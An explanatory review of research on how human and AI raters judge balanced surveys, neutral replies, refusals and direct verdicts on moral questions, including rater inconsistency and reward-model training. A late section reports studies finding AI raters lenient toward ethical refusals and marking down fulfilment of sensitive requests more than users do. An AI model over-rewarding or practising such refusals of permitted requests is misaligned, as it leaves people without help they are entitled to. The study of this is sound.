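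Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. For hate speech and school vouchers, the best answers reached about 0.70 with both. In 2025, Stray guessed that only 20% of each side might approve of even the best answer to a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. PARETO doesn't include that question, so he could still be right about it.

Each side's approval was about 0.06 lower for the balanced answers than for an answer that argued its own case, a small drop given that the balanced answers included opponents' arguments. On average, then, people who disagreed about a policy approved of the same answer to a question about it.

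This agreement didn't extend to the one-sided answers. The same text scored about 0.75 with one side and below 0.5 with the other, so participants' views of the policy strongly affected their views of the answer. Asking about fairness instead of approval didn't remove the effect. On the statement "This AI response is fair", the balanced answers scored at most 2% lower on average than the answers that argued only for the participant's own side, so people apparently found hearing only their own case about as fair as hearing both. Stray's original proposal used a narrower question, whether the text fairly represents your view among others. The PARETO participants also judged whether the answer included their view, and the overall pattern was similar, though wording can change individual ratings.

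Answers to the charged questions from Reddit received lower approval than answers to neutral questions on the same issues. An evaluation that uses only calm, carefully worded questions would probably make chatbots look more acceptable than they are.

### Where balance cost most

On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer that argued their case. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval of the balanced answer was 14% lower. Because the format gave both sides equal space, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all.

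The format may also have contributed because each side's case was shorter in the balanced answer than in the one-sided answer, and some participants may have wanted the arguments that were cut. But the cases were shorter on all 20 issues, so this can't easily explain why abortion lost so much more than the rest.

The result for abortion is awkward because abortion is the standard example of a question that calls for a survey of views. The two sides disagree partly about whether the question is open. A person who believes that abortion kills a child may see a balanced answer much as most people would see one about slavery.

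The same objection appears in the written comments. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers replied, "There are not two sides of this coin." The best answers on school vouchers did well with both sides, so some people reject balance altogether even when the average rating is high.

Few participants complained of false balance, the charge that an answer treats unequal positions as equal. Stray and colleagues counted an answer as disliked when a participant's average over all seven statements was 0.25 or lower. By that measure, participants disliked 4% of the balanced answers they read, 7% of the defaults and 14% of the one-sided answers. A language model sorted the comments on disliked answers by reason, and false balance appeared in 10% of those on balanced answers and 6% of those on defaults. If participants read each kind of answer equally often, the 10% amounts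 to roughly 15 complaints from about 3,700 readings of balanced answers.

More of the critics had the opposite complaint, that the answer was one-sided. This appeared in 45% of comments on disliked balanced answers, although the format gave both sides the same length. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Another 20% of the comments called the balanced answer unclear or incoherent, twice the rate for defaults.

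Some participants wanted the chatbot to take a position. Among comments on answers that participants liked, 26% of those on one-sided answers, 20% of those on default answers and 9% of those on balanced answers praised a reasoned position. The 9% is surprisingly high, since balanced answers took no position. One participant liked Grok's default answer on gun control because it gave its view immediately and didn't sugar-coat it.

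### From approval to preference

PARETO is the best evidence that opposing groups can accept the same balanced answer, but it does not show that they would prefer it to one that gives a verdict. Each participant rated one answer per issue, so nobody compared two answers to the same question, and average ratings from different people can't replace that comparison.

Suppose 100 conservatives each read a balanced answer and one that argues their case. Fifty rate the balanced answer one step higher on the five-point scale, 37 rate it two steps lower, and 13 rate the two equally. One step is worth 0.25, so the balanced answer's average is 0.06 lower, the same difference as in the table. In a direct choice, though, the balanced answer would win 50 to 37. The average would also be 0.06 lower if 24 people rated the balanced answer one step lower and 76 rated the two equally, but then the balanced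 answer would lose 24 to 0. A reward model learns from choices, so it would learn to favor the balanced answer from the first group and the one-sided answer from the second.

None of the planned stances was a qualified verdict, which would say what is right and then give the main opposing reason. Some default answers may have taken that form, but the researchers grouped defaults by model, not by kind of answer. GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced answers to a fixed plan, and its one-sided answers argued for a position without conceding anything. The results therefore show that balanced answers did better than one-sided advocacy, but not how they compare with qualified verdicts. A good qualified verdict might have done nearly as well as the balanced answers among people who disagreed with it, or as badly as the one-sided answers.

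The questions were about public policy, and the participants had not asked them. A participant could enjoy a clear account of both sides of a stranger's question about carbon taxes without having to act on it. The daughter of the woman with dementia, by contrast, has to say something to her mother this afternoon. No large groups campaign for and against her lie, so it is also unclear whose approval an answer to her should balance.

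### Advisers who stay neutral

A balanced answer tells people something about the issue. A speaker can also stay neutral by declining to take a side, but psychologists have found that listeners often react badly to this.

*When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) studied people who avoid taking sides in moral and political disputes. Florida Tech's *Opinion Neutrality Risk* describes the evidence as 11 experiments using invented scenarios, real press clips and economic games with incentives, with more than 4,000 adults in total. Silver and Shaw found that people were not distrusted for staying neutral when they had no incentive to manage the impression they made.

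Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, reports on 11 more recent North American studies by Gabrielle Adams of the University of Virginia and her colleagues. Participants doubted that people who claimed to be neutral on controversial issues really were, and judged them to be about as immoral as people who held the opposing view. A speaker who stays neutral to avoid offending anyone may therefore offend both sides.

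Openly disagreeing can earn some respect. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *I Trust You to Disagree*, research by Julian Zlatev of Harvard suggests that people may see more integrity in an opponent who cares about an issue than in a fence-sitter with no strong feelings, probably because caring signals that a person will stick to their principles under pressure.

People also gain little trust by staying neutral when somebody has plainly done wrong. In *The impact of moral judgment on bystanders’ interpersonal trust*, participants trusted people who condemned a moral violation more than people who stayed neutral about it, and they trusted the neutral people no more than those who approved of it. This fits the view that listing the different positions is the wrong way to answer a settled moral question.

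These findings seem to conflict with PARETO, where neutral answers did well. This may be because PARETO's balanced answers set out each side's arguments, whereas a person who stays out of a dispute may contribute nothing to it. Similarly, raters in PRISM marked down refusals to give an opinion, but they favoured a neutral tone and substantive information.

PARETO's questions could be used to test this explanation. Some ask for the chatbot's own view, such as "What are your opinions on gun control?", and a balanced answer sidesteps them, however informative it is. Others, such as "Why do we even have an electoral college?", can get a balanced answer that doesn't sidestep anything. If people dislike evasion, the balanced answers should have lost more approval on the questions that ask for an opinion. Stray and colleagues grouped the questions by how charged they were, not by whether they asked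 for an opinion, but the data are public, so somebody could check.

### Uncertainty or evasion

An adviser who doesn't give a verdict may be evasive or may not know the answer. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, studied advisers who don't know, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure", but did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was more likely than another.

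So the participants disliked an adviser who seemed unsure, but not advice that made the uncertainty clear. When they chose between advisers directly, most preferred the one who included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was that participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably". In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people tended to follow a numerical forecast more when it came with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value.

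Advice about honesty and grief has no confidence interval, but the distinction still applies. If the adviser says "I'm not sure," the daughter learns only that the adviser is uncertain. She learns what the answer depends on when the adviser says "It's fine if she forgets within minutes, and less clearly fine if she remembers." By analogy with the forecasts, people should accept the second answer more readily. The exception suggests that adding a single "probably" to a confident verdict may do more harm than fully explaining what would change the verdict.

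The analogy with forecasting is imperfect because listeners can later judge a forecast by what happened, but nobody can check a moral verdict that way. Moral doubt may remain even after every fact is known. Gaertig and Simmons's findings therefore support hedges that reflect missing facts better than hedges that reflect moral doubt.

These studies suggest that people object more to evasion than to uncertainty. They tolerate doubt when it comes with information, and distrust neutrality when the speaker seems to gain from it. But one group of researchers tested forecasts and the others tested people with reputations to protect, so it is unclear how listeners apply this to a chatbot. Some may accept that a chatbot has no opinion to conceal, while others may reason that the company behind it sells to people of every party and has an obvious motive to avoid offence.

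### Moral advice from chatbots

Experiments with chatbots have so far tested verdicts more than hedged answers. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues in which 286 American adults compared ten pairs of written replies to moral questions. GPT-4 wrote one reply in each pair and a college-educated person wrote the other. The questions ranged from whether it is wrong to punch a delivery boy in the nose to whether a man may wear a ripped T-shirt to his mother's funeral.

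Reynolds (2024), in *AI’s moral musings seem more convincing than humans’*, reports that participants who did not know the source rated GPT-4's replies as more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent and rational than humans’, and were more likely to agree with them. The preference was stronger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention.

The experiment shows that people can like a chatbot's moral judgements, but not that they prefer them to replies that survey different views, because both replies in each pair explained why an act was or wasn't wrong. It may not even show a preference for the chatbot's moral reasoning, since the length and wording of its replies could also have affected the ratings. After learning that a computer had written one reply in each pair, about 80% of participants identified the computer's reply in more than half of the pairs. About 70% of all participants mentioned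 its length as a clue, and about 70% mentioned its wording.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) studied how people respond to a moral verdict. They asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him. The advice either included an argument or gave only the verdict, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser.

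When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70% of those advised to push the stranger thought it right to do so, compared with 27% of those advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the results for the human adviser were similar. The researchers think that people find a dilemma a burden, accept almost any advice that relieves them of it, and then find reasons to think the advice was good.

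A chatbot that surveys the positions might leave people freer to decide for themselves, but Krügel and colleagues did not test one. They are doubtful about training chatbots to decline moral advice, because so many everyday decisions involve moral dilemmas that a chatbot which kept declining would be fairly useless.

The participants did notice the arguments. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 when it gave reasons and 3.29 when it did not. A rater choosing between the two versions would probably prefer the one with reasons, although the reasons had no detectable effect on participants' subsequent moral judgments.

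## Why one person's ratings contradict each other

People with different moral views rate answers differently, but one person's ratings can also conflict. Suppose a rater sees two answers to the daughter who asks whether she may lie to her mother. One is the survey of what people think, and the other is the qualified verdict that the lie isn't wrong if the truth would only make her mother grieve again. The rater could contradict herself in four ways.

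| What changes | What the rater does |
|---|---|
| Only the day | She picks the survey on Monday and the verdict on Thursday. |
| The format | Scoring each answer alone, she gives the survey 6 out of 7 and the verdict 5. Seeing them side by side, she picks the verdict. |
| The criterion | She picks the verdict as more helpful, but the survey as fairer or more honest. |
| What the verdict says | She prefers a verdict to the survey if it permits the lie, as she would. If it condemns the lie, she prefers the survey. |

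A rater who changes her criterion isn't necessarily inconsistent, because she is answering a different question. If she prefers only verdicts she agrees with, she may want the daughter to get good advice. Her labels conflict once developers treat them all as judgments about whether verdicts are better than surveys. Developers can't tell from a label which question she was answering.

### The same choice on different days

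The most detailed evidence on repeated moral choices comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled so that participants would not recognise the pairs.

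In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer and three divided the participants. For each pair, the researchers measured how often a person made their more frequent choice. Someone tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on this measure. The 52 participants averaged at least 99% on the obvious pairs and 86% to 88% on the divisive ones. Only five never changed an answer.

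Two labels from the same person conflict more often than you would expect from these figures. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time has about a 24% chance (2 × 0.86 × 0.14) of giving different answers on two occasions.

Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well. Participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to correct one in fewer than 2% of trials. On the divisive pairs, they spent longer on their unusual choices than on their usual ones (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one case). They wavered most when the two patients were nearly tied by the participants' own standards, which the researchers estimated from their other choices.

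In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Some people relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, while others kept changing the weight they gave to different features.

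Boerstler and colleagues had used such models to compare each person's judgments across sessions. Models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. The 80% figure somewhat exaggerates people's inconsistency because the models are imperfect. Even models fitted to a simulated participant who always followed one rule agreed only 89% of the time.

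Choosing a patient is different from choosing an answer, and neither study shows how often a rater would switch between a survey and a verdict. By analogy, a rater should switch quite often when both answers to the daughter seem to have merit, and hardly ever when comparing a thoughtful verdict with a curt refusal.

### Scored alone or compared

A rater who reads the survey by itself may find it thorough and not notice that it contains no recommendation for the daughter. The omission is obvious when the survey appears next to a verdict. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose one option over another but give the other a higher number, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

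*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) looked for the same effect in ratings of chatbot answers to general instructions. One group of crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another chose the better of two answers or called them equal. Across 500 comparisons, the scores and the direct choices disagreed 59% of the time. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14% of comparisons, about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

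Thirteen people gave the scores and 13 others made the comparisons, so these figures do not measure how often one person contradicts herself. Even among people using the same method, a fourth worker's choice matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks and picked opposite winners in 9% of comparisons.

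The rating scale is probably not the only cause. When Bansal and colleagues had workers score two answers side by side on the same 1 to 7 scale, the resulting order still disagreed with the separate scores 58% of the time, again counting ties. Seeing both answers together may have changed what the workers noticed.

Nobody seems to have run this comparison on moral answers with the same raters throughout, so it is unclear how well PARETO's separate ratings would predict choices between two answers.

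### A different criterion, or a different verdict

The same raters can judge the same answers differently when the criterion changes. In PARETO, balanced answers did better against one-sided ones when participants judged fairness than when they judged approval. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF had to use one label for both helpfulness and honesty. A rater who finds a direct answer more helpful but a survey of views more honest has to decide how much each quality counts, and she may decide differently next time.

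Raters may not apply a criterion even when it is precise. Earlier research collected in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are. A rater asked which answer is more honest may likewise favor the one that sounds more confident, even though "I don't know" could be more honest.

The same review cites evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them. This fits the PARETO results, in which the two sides differed in their approval of one-sided answers. The two sides were different people, so the gap doesn't prove that any one person would switch from wanting a verdict to wanting an overview of different positions. But a supporter of legal abortion who praises a chatbot for being frank when it agrees with her might well ask it to be more balanced if it disagreed.

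### Answers given because someone asked

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave seemingly random answers. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of the ratings used to train chatbots are non-attitudes too.

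Researchers can test a rater's consistency in four ways. They can ask her to judge the same item at another time, the same content in different words, or the same two answers in reverse order, or they can check whether her ratings of different items about the same value are compatible. When items are repeated, her consistency is the share of repeats on which she gives the same label. On a 100-point scale, scores within 15 points of each other can count as the same.

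The researchers used PRISM to study repeated ratings over time. They found 44 cases in which a participant scored identical answers to identical prompts at least 15 points apart, and sorted these cases by probable cause.

| Probable cause | Cases | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
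| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot, from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: the task failed | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, with methods that preserve differences between people |

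The most relevant reply is the one about Kanye West, which disclaimed any strong opinion and said that judging someone's character means looking at their conduct over time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the rater saw the reply as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. If so, one person can hold both of the opinions about neutral answers that divide raters.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. In the researchers' main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (about 20%) differed by at least 15 points. But they had matched the pairs by prompt, and in 70 of the 136 the answers were different, so a rater could reasonably score them differently. The 44 cases avoid this problem, but they include only ratings that changed, so they can't show how often ratings change.

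A person may also have rated the same answer differently depending on which other answers appeared with it. PRISM participants often scored competing answers side by side, so an ordinary greeting might have received 100 next to a poor reply and 10 next to a better one.

Only four of the 44 cases concerned questions about values, and the researchers classed none of the four as a non-attitude. This is weak evidence that moral ratings are free of non-attitudes, because the researchers looked for non-attitudes where they could imagine no reasonable preference, as with a greeting. People can plausibly have preferences about moral answers, so if a rater had picked a number at random for the Kanye West reply, the researchers would probably have classed the rating as a "constructed preference".

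The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. One researcher judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent in everything but wording. In 16.7% of 281 observations, the same person's ratings of an equivalent pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate the same controls while suppressing automatic shutdown. In four other pairs, the researcher judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, and in 7.9% of observations the rater scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. These rates are rough because they are based on only seven pairs and one researcher's judgments.

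### Random reversals and systematic ones

In PluriHarms, raters were about equally inconsistent on two equivalent pairs, but the average rating shifted much more on one than on the other. About 24% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points on the reactor pair, and about 22% did so on a pair about finding weaknesses in software. On the software pair, the changes went both ways and nearly cancelled, leaving average ratings of 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, a difference of about 15 points.

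Random reversals make a real preference look weaker. Suppose raters would choose the verdict over the survey in 80% of comparisons after careful thought, but 14% of their labels flip at random. The labels then favor the verdict in 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 72%, of comparisons. With enough labels, developers can still be confident that raters prefer the verdict.

When raters' reversals follow an irrelevant feature such as length, the results can show a preference that nobody has. Suppose raters split evenly between hedged and direct answers when they have a view, but pick the longer answer in the 30% of comparisons where they have none. If the hedged answer is always longer, it wins all of that 30% and half of the remaining 70%, for a total of 65%. Collecting more labels would make developers more certain of this figure without correcting it.

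Raters' preference for verdicts they agree with has a similar effect. If 70% of raters think the lie is acceptable, and each prefers a verdict to the survey only when it matches their own view, then a verdict permitting the lie beats the survey 70% of the time and a verdict condemning it does so 30% of the time. A dataset that contained only the permissive verdict would suggest that most raters want verdicts.

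The format used to collect ratings can still affect results after a reward model is trained on them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's separate scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 answers from a small model. They measured the win rate, which is how often people preferred the selected answers to those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, selection by the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the score-trained one. When people scored answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. Each reward model outperformed the other when people judged answers in the format it was trained on.

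Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings. The more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points higher, and removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. But here they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across prompts on one theme. Someone who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones will vary more than someone who rates them all 95. The researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale in general, but this may not fully solve the problem.

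### Do unstable ratings express a preference?

The case against treating such ratings as preferences can be put more strongly than Ghafouri and colleagues put it:

1. A label expresses a preference only if the rater would give it again when nothing relevant to the answers had changed.
2. The day, the wording of an equivalent prompt and an answer's position on the screen are not relevant.
3. On moral questions, raters often change their labels when only these things change.
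4. Therefore, many labels on moral questions express no preference, and a chatbot trained on them learns something other than what people want.

The first premise is too strict. A rater who chooses the verdict on seven days out of ten leans towards verdicts, even though she contradicts herself on the other three. The Bradley-Terry formula was designed for inconsistent choices like these. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and say that training on a preference that appears in 75% of contexts can be defensible. But they object that a single label isn't enough to show whether the rater leans either way.

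An even split is also ambiguous. A rater who alternates between the hedged answer and the direct one may have no opinion, or she may firmly believe that they are equally good. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients can change her choice each time without changing how she decides. Letting raters mark two answers as equal would capture some of these cases. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the majority label for direct comparisons was "equal" in 31% of cases.

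The third premise has limited support so far. People repeated their usual choice about 87% of the time on the divisive kidney pairs, which is far from random. The largest swings in PRISM and PluriHarms concerned greetings, factual questions and harmful requests. None of these studies repeatedly asked raters to choose between a survey and a verdict.

Some reversals are also reasonable. A rater who reads the survey on Monday might think about her own grandmother and decide by Thursday that the daughter needs a clear answer. If she then keeps choosing the verdict, she has probably changed her mind, and her later labels are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone whether participants who came to rely on fewer features had clarified their values or become tired, so they argue that researchers need to ask people to explain their decisions.

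The argument is strongest for reversals that depend on wording or format. Averaging works for a rater who leans one way and sometimes strays, but not for one who reliably prefers the survey when scoring answers one at a time and the verdict when comparing them. Her average depends on how often developers use each format, so they would be choosing the result without knowing it.

One remedy that Ghafouri and colleagues propose is to weight raters by consistency:

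$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \text{Reliability}_a \cdot \mathcal{L}_a$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the part of the reward model's training loss that comes from rater $a$'s labels, and $\text{Reliability}_a$ combines her results on the four tests. Labels from a rater with a reliability of 0.5 would count half as much as labels from one with a reliability of 1. The researchers say it is still unknown whether this weighting produces better reward models.

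On moral questions, giving consistent raters more weight could favor careless raters over thoughtful ones. Someone who always picks the direct answer without reading the hedged one would pass every consistency test, while someone who sees merit in both would lose influence for wavering. Consistent raters can also be applying a criterion the developers never intended, which repeating the question won't reveal.

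Ghafouri and colleagues suggest starting by repeating a small share of the comparisons, which would be cheaper than running all four tests on everyone. Developers could also ask raters to explain each changed choice in a sentence. "I didn't notice before that it never answers her" would be a good reason to trust the later label, and "they both seemed fine" would be a reason to record a tie.

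## How AI raters judge opinions, neutrality and refusals

Developers who find human ratings too erratic can use AI raters instead. A language model usually makes the same choice each time it compares the same two answers, but on moral questions this consistency helps only if the choice is a good one. AI raters also differ from people, and from each other, in how they treat opinions and refusals.

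### What the rater reads

Suppose a developer wants an AI rater to compare the survey and the qualified verdict on the dementia question. The rater receives one prompt containing an instruction, the daughter's question, and the two answers under labels such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It may write a short explanation before naming the better answer.

AI raters often receive general instructions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested 15 AI raters with an instruction that lists six criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and tells the rater to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. A rater given such an instruction for the dementia question would have to decide for itself whether helpful advice needs a conclusion, as a crowdworker does.

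Alternatively, the developer can show the rater one answer at a time and supply a rubric. The hedging rubric in *Jagged Judges* describes each point on its five-point scale and includes an instruction to consider only the response, not the conversation before it. The score therefore measures how much an answer hedges, not whether the question called for hedging. A developer who used it in training would still have to decide whether to reward or penalize a 5 on the dementia question.

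The order of the answers can also affect comparisons. Zheng and colleagues found that order affected their raters more on open questions, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics, and more when the two answers came from models of similar quality. Both conditions apply when a rater compares a good survey with a good verdict on a moral question. Newer models are less affected by order. The general-purpose language models of 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested hardly ever changed their choice when the answers were swapped. But one answer in each pair was known to be better, so the task was probably easier than choosing between two good answers to the daughter.

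### Opinions and uncertainty in 27,734 comparisons

The broadest comparison of AI and human preferences is *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), which uses the method that Movva and colleagues applied to human ratings. It draws 27,734 pairs of answers from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and excludes questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose the better answer in every pair, with the two answers in random order.

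| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the same choice as the human rater | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Made the same choice as the other two models, on average | 81.9% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Chose the answer shown second | 53.1% | 61.2% | 52.1% |

Claude chose the second answer in 61.2% of pairs, which is what you would expect if it automatically picked the second answer in about 22% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Because the order was random, this tendency made Claude's choices noisier but didn't favour any one kind of answer.

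The first two rows also imply that the models often disagreed with the human choice on the same pairs. If two models each match the person on 70% of pairs and match each other on 82%, both must have disagreed with the person on about 21%. If their disagreements were independent, both would disagree with the person on only 9%. The models may share preferences that people lack. Or the human labels may be noisy, so that two models that both pick the more popular answer will disagree with the same unusual labels. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

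The researchers then looked for features on which AI and human raters differed. A sparse autoencoder found 32 features, 18 of which had descriptions that passed a check for accuracy. Four of them bear on opinions, uncertainty and refusals:

- **Personal stance:** Claude was the only one of the three models to mark down answers that expressed a personal stance or identity without mentioning AI limitations or adding a disclaimer.
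- **Sensitive requests:** Claude's change in win rate for fulfilling a potentially sensitive request, instead of refusing, was about four points lower than people's. The other two models were closer to people.
- **Harmful requests:** For fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests, the change was about six points lower than people's for both Claude and GPT-5.1.
- **Concreteness:** All three models favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes. People favoured answers that emphasised flexibility or embracing uncertainty.

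The first result suggests that the choice of AI rater could affect whether a chatbot learns to give opinions. But the feature covers both personal stance and personal identity. A chatbot that claims to have grown up in Ohio expresses an identity without a disclaimer, and Claude may have marked down such answers because they were false. That reason wouldn't apply to a qualified verdict such as "No, it isn't wrong", which makes no claim about the speaker's life.

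The difference over uncertainty doesn't show that AI raters dislike "I'm not sure" or that people like it, because an answer that tells someone to embrace uncertainty about a new career may itself be entirely confident.

These effects, like those Movva and colleagues measured, are only correlations. The pairs also included creative writing and everyday advice, and the researchers reported no separate results for moral questions. The effects suggest how these models might treat a moral opinion, but none of the models had to choose between a verdict and a survey of views on the same question.

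Wedgwood and colleagues also examined comments from two Reddit forums, one on academic life and one on legal problems. People who post there usually need to decide what to do, as the daughter does. GPT-5.1 agreed with the readers' votes only about 30% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have systematically favoured the less popular comments. On legal problems, its preference for clarifying facts or formal procedures over steps such as filing lawsuits or installing surveillance equipment was about 16 points stronger than readers'. Readers rated automated posts that pointed to outside resources highly, but the model marked them down. Votes on Reddit are a poor test of legal advice, so readers' preferences aren't necessarily better. But 70% agreement on a broad mixture of prompts evidently doesn't reliably predict agreement on a particular kind of question.

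### Refusals on moral grounds

An earlier comparison, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), found a larger gap on refusals. It used 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where the person who wrote the prompt also votes on the answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the answers by whether they refused or only added a disclaimer, and by whether the reason was ethical or technical. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs.

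The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of answer won, lost and tied.

| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

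Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with users, but this ratio exaggerates the difference. GPT-4o rejected them about as often as users did (50% versus 51% of the time). The extra wins came from comparisons that users had called ties. For instance, if both models refused, a user might rate them equally, while an AI rater might pick the more polished refusal.

Pasch also ran a regression that accounts for length, similarity to the prompt and the kind of answer on the other side. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with users and with GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. Users declared ties almost as often for technical refusals as for ethical ones, so if ties explained the whole gap between users and AI raters on ethical refusals, the AI raters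 should have been more lenient than users about both kinds.

Pasch calls this leniency a moderation bias. He suggests that models favor refusals when they act as raters because they were trained to refuse harmful requests. Another possibility is that users judged refusals more harshly because they had been denied help they wanted, whereas the AI rater had asked for nothing. A human rater who had not written the prompt might have been more lenient too.

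Chatbot users also react to refusals outside such comparisons. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's analysis of the votes makes no causal adjustment, and proposes a natural experiment. Because a model samples its words at random, it sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after refusals and after answers. The data allowed a precise estimate for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. Users' dislike of refusals therefore seems real but far from universal. Kireyev notes that the method would also work for hedging. It could show whether users are more likely to ask a follow-up question after a survey of views than after a verdict, although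 a follow-up could mean either interest or frustration.

The ethical refusals in Pasch's data cited concerns such as harm or illegality, so they are weak evidence of how an AI rater would judge a refusal to the daughter. Disclaimers are more relevant here, and AI raters treated them much as users did. After the adjustments, responses with disclaimers did 5 to 12 points worse with users and with both models.

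### Agreement about the answers, disagreement about which is better

AI raters may disagree because they judge an answer's attributes differently or because they prefer different attributes. To separate these possibilities, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 AI raters choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. They separately asked the raters which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity and explicit uncertainty. They asked each attribute question with the answers in both orders, which took 182.7 million requests.

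On the 11,524 pairs of answers that most divided the AI raters, two raters chose the same answer 49.8% of the time but agreed on the answers' attributes 84.3% of the time. In one pair about home workouts, 19 raters split 8 to 11 on which answer was better, but all 19 found the second more specific. In a small experiment, seven people judged 21 cases that had divided the AI raters. Two people chose the same answer 57.6% of the time and agreed on the attributes 92.8% of the time.

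Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each AI rater gave to each attribute. When they split a rater's choices in half, the weights from the two halves were nearly the same, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99. The weights of different raters had an average correlation of only 0.61. Even two versions of Google's Gemma model differed. One weighted following instructions above correctness, and the other weighted empathy above correctness.

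By analogy, AI raters would probably agree that the survey is more balanced and the verdict more direct, but disagree about which the daughter should get. Each rater would apply fairly stable priorities, so a developer choosing a rater would also be choosing how much directness counts.

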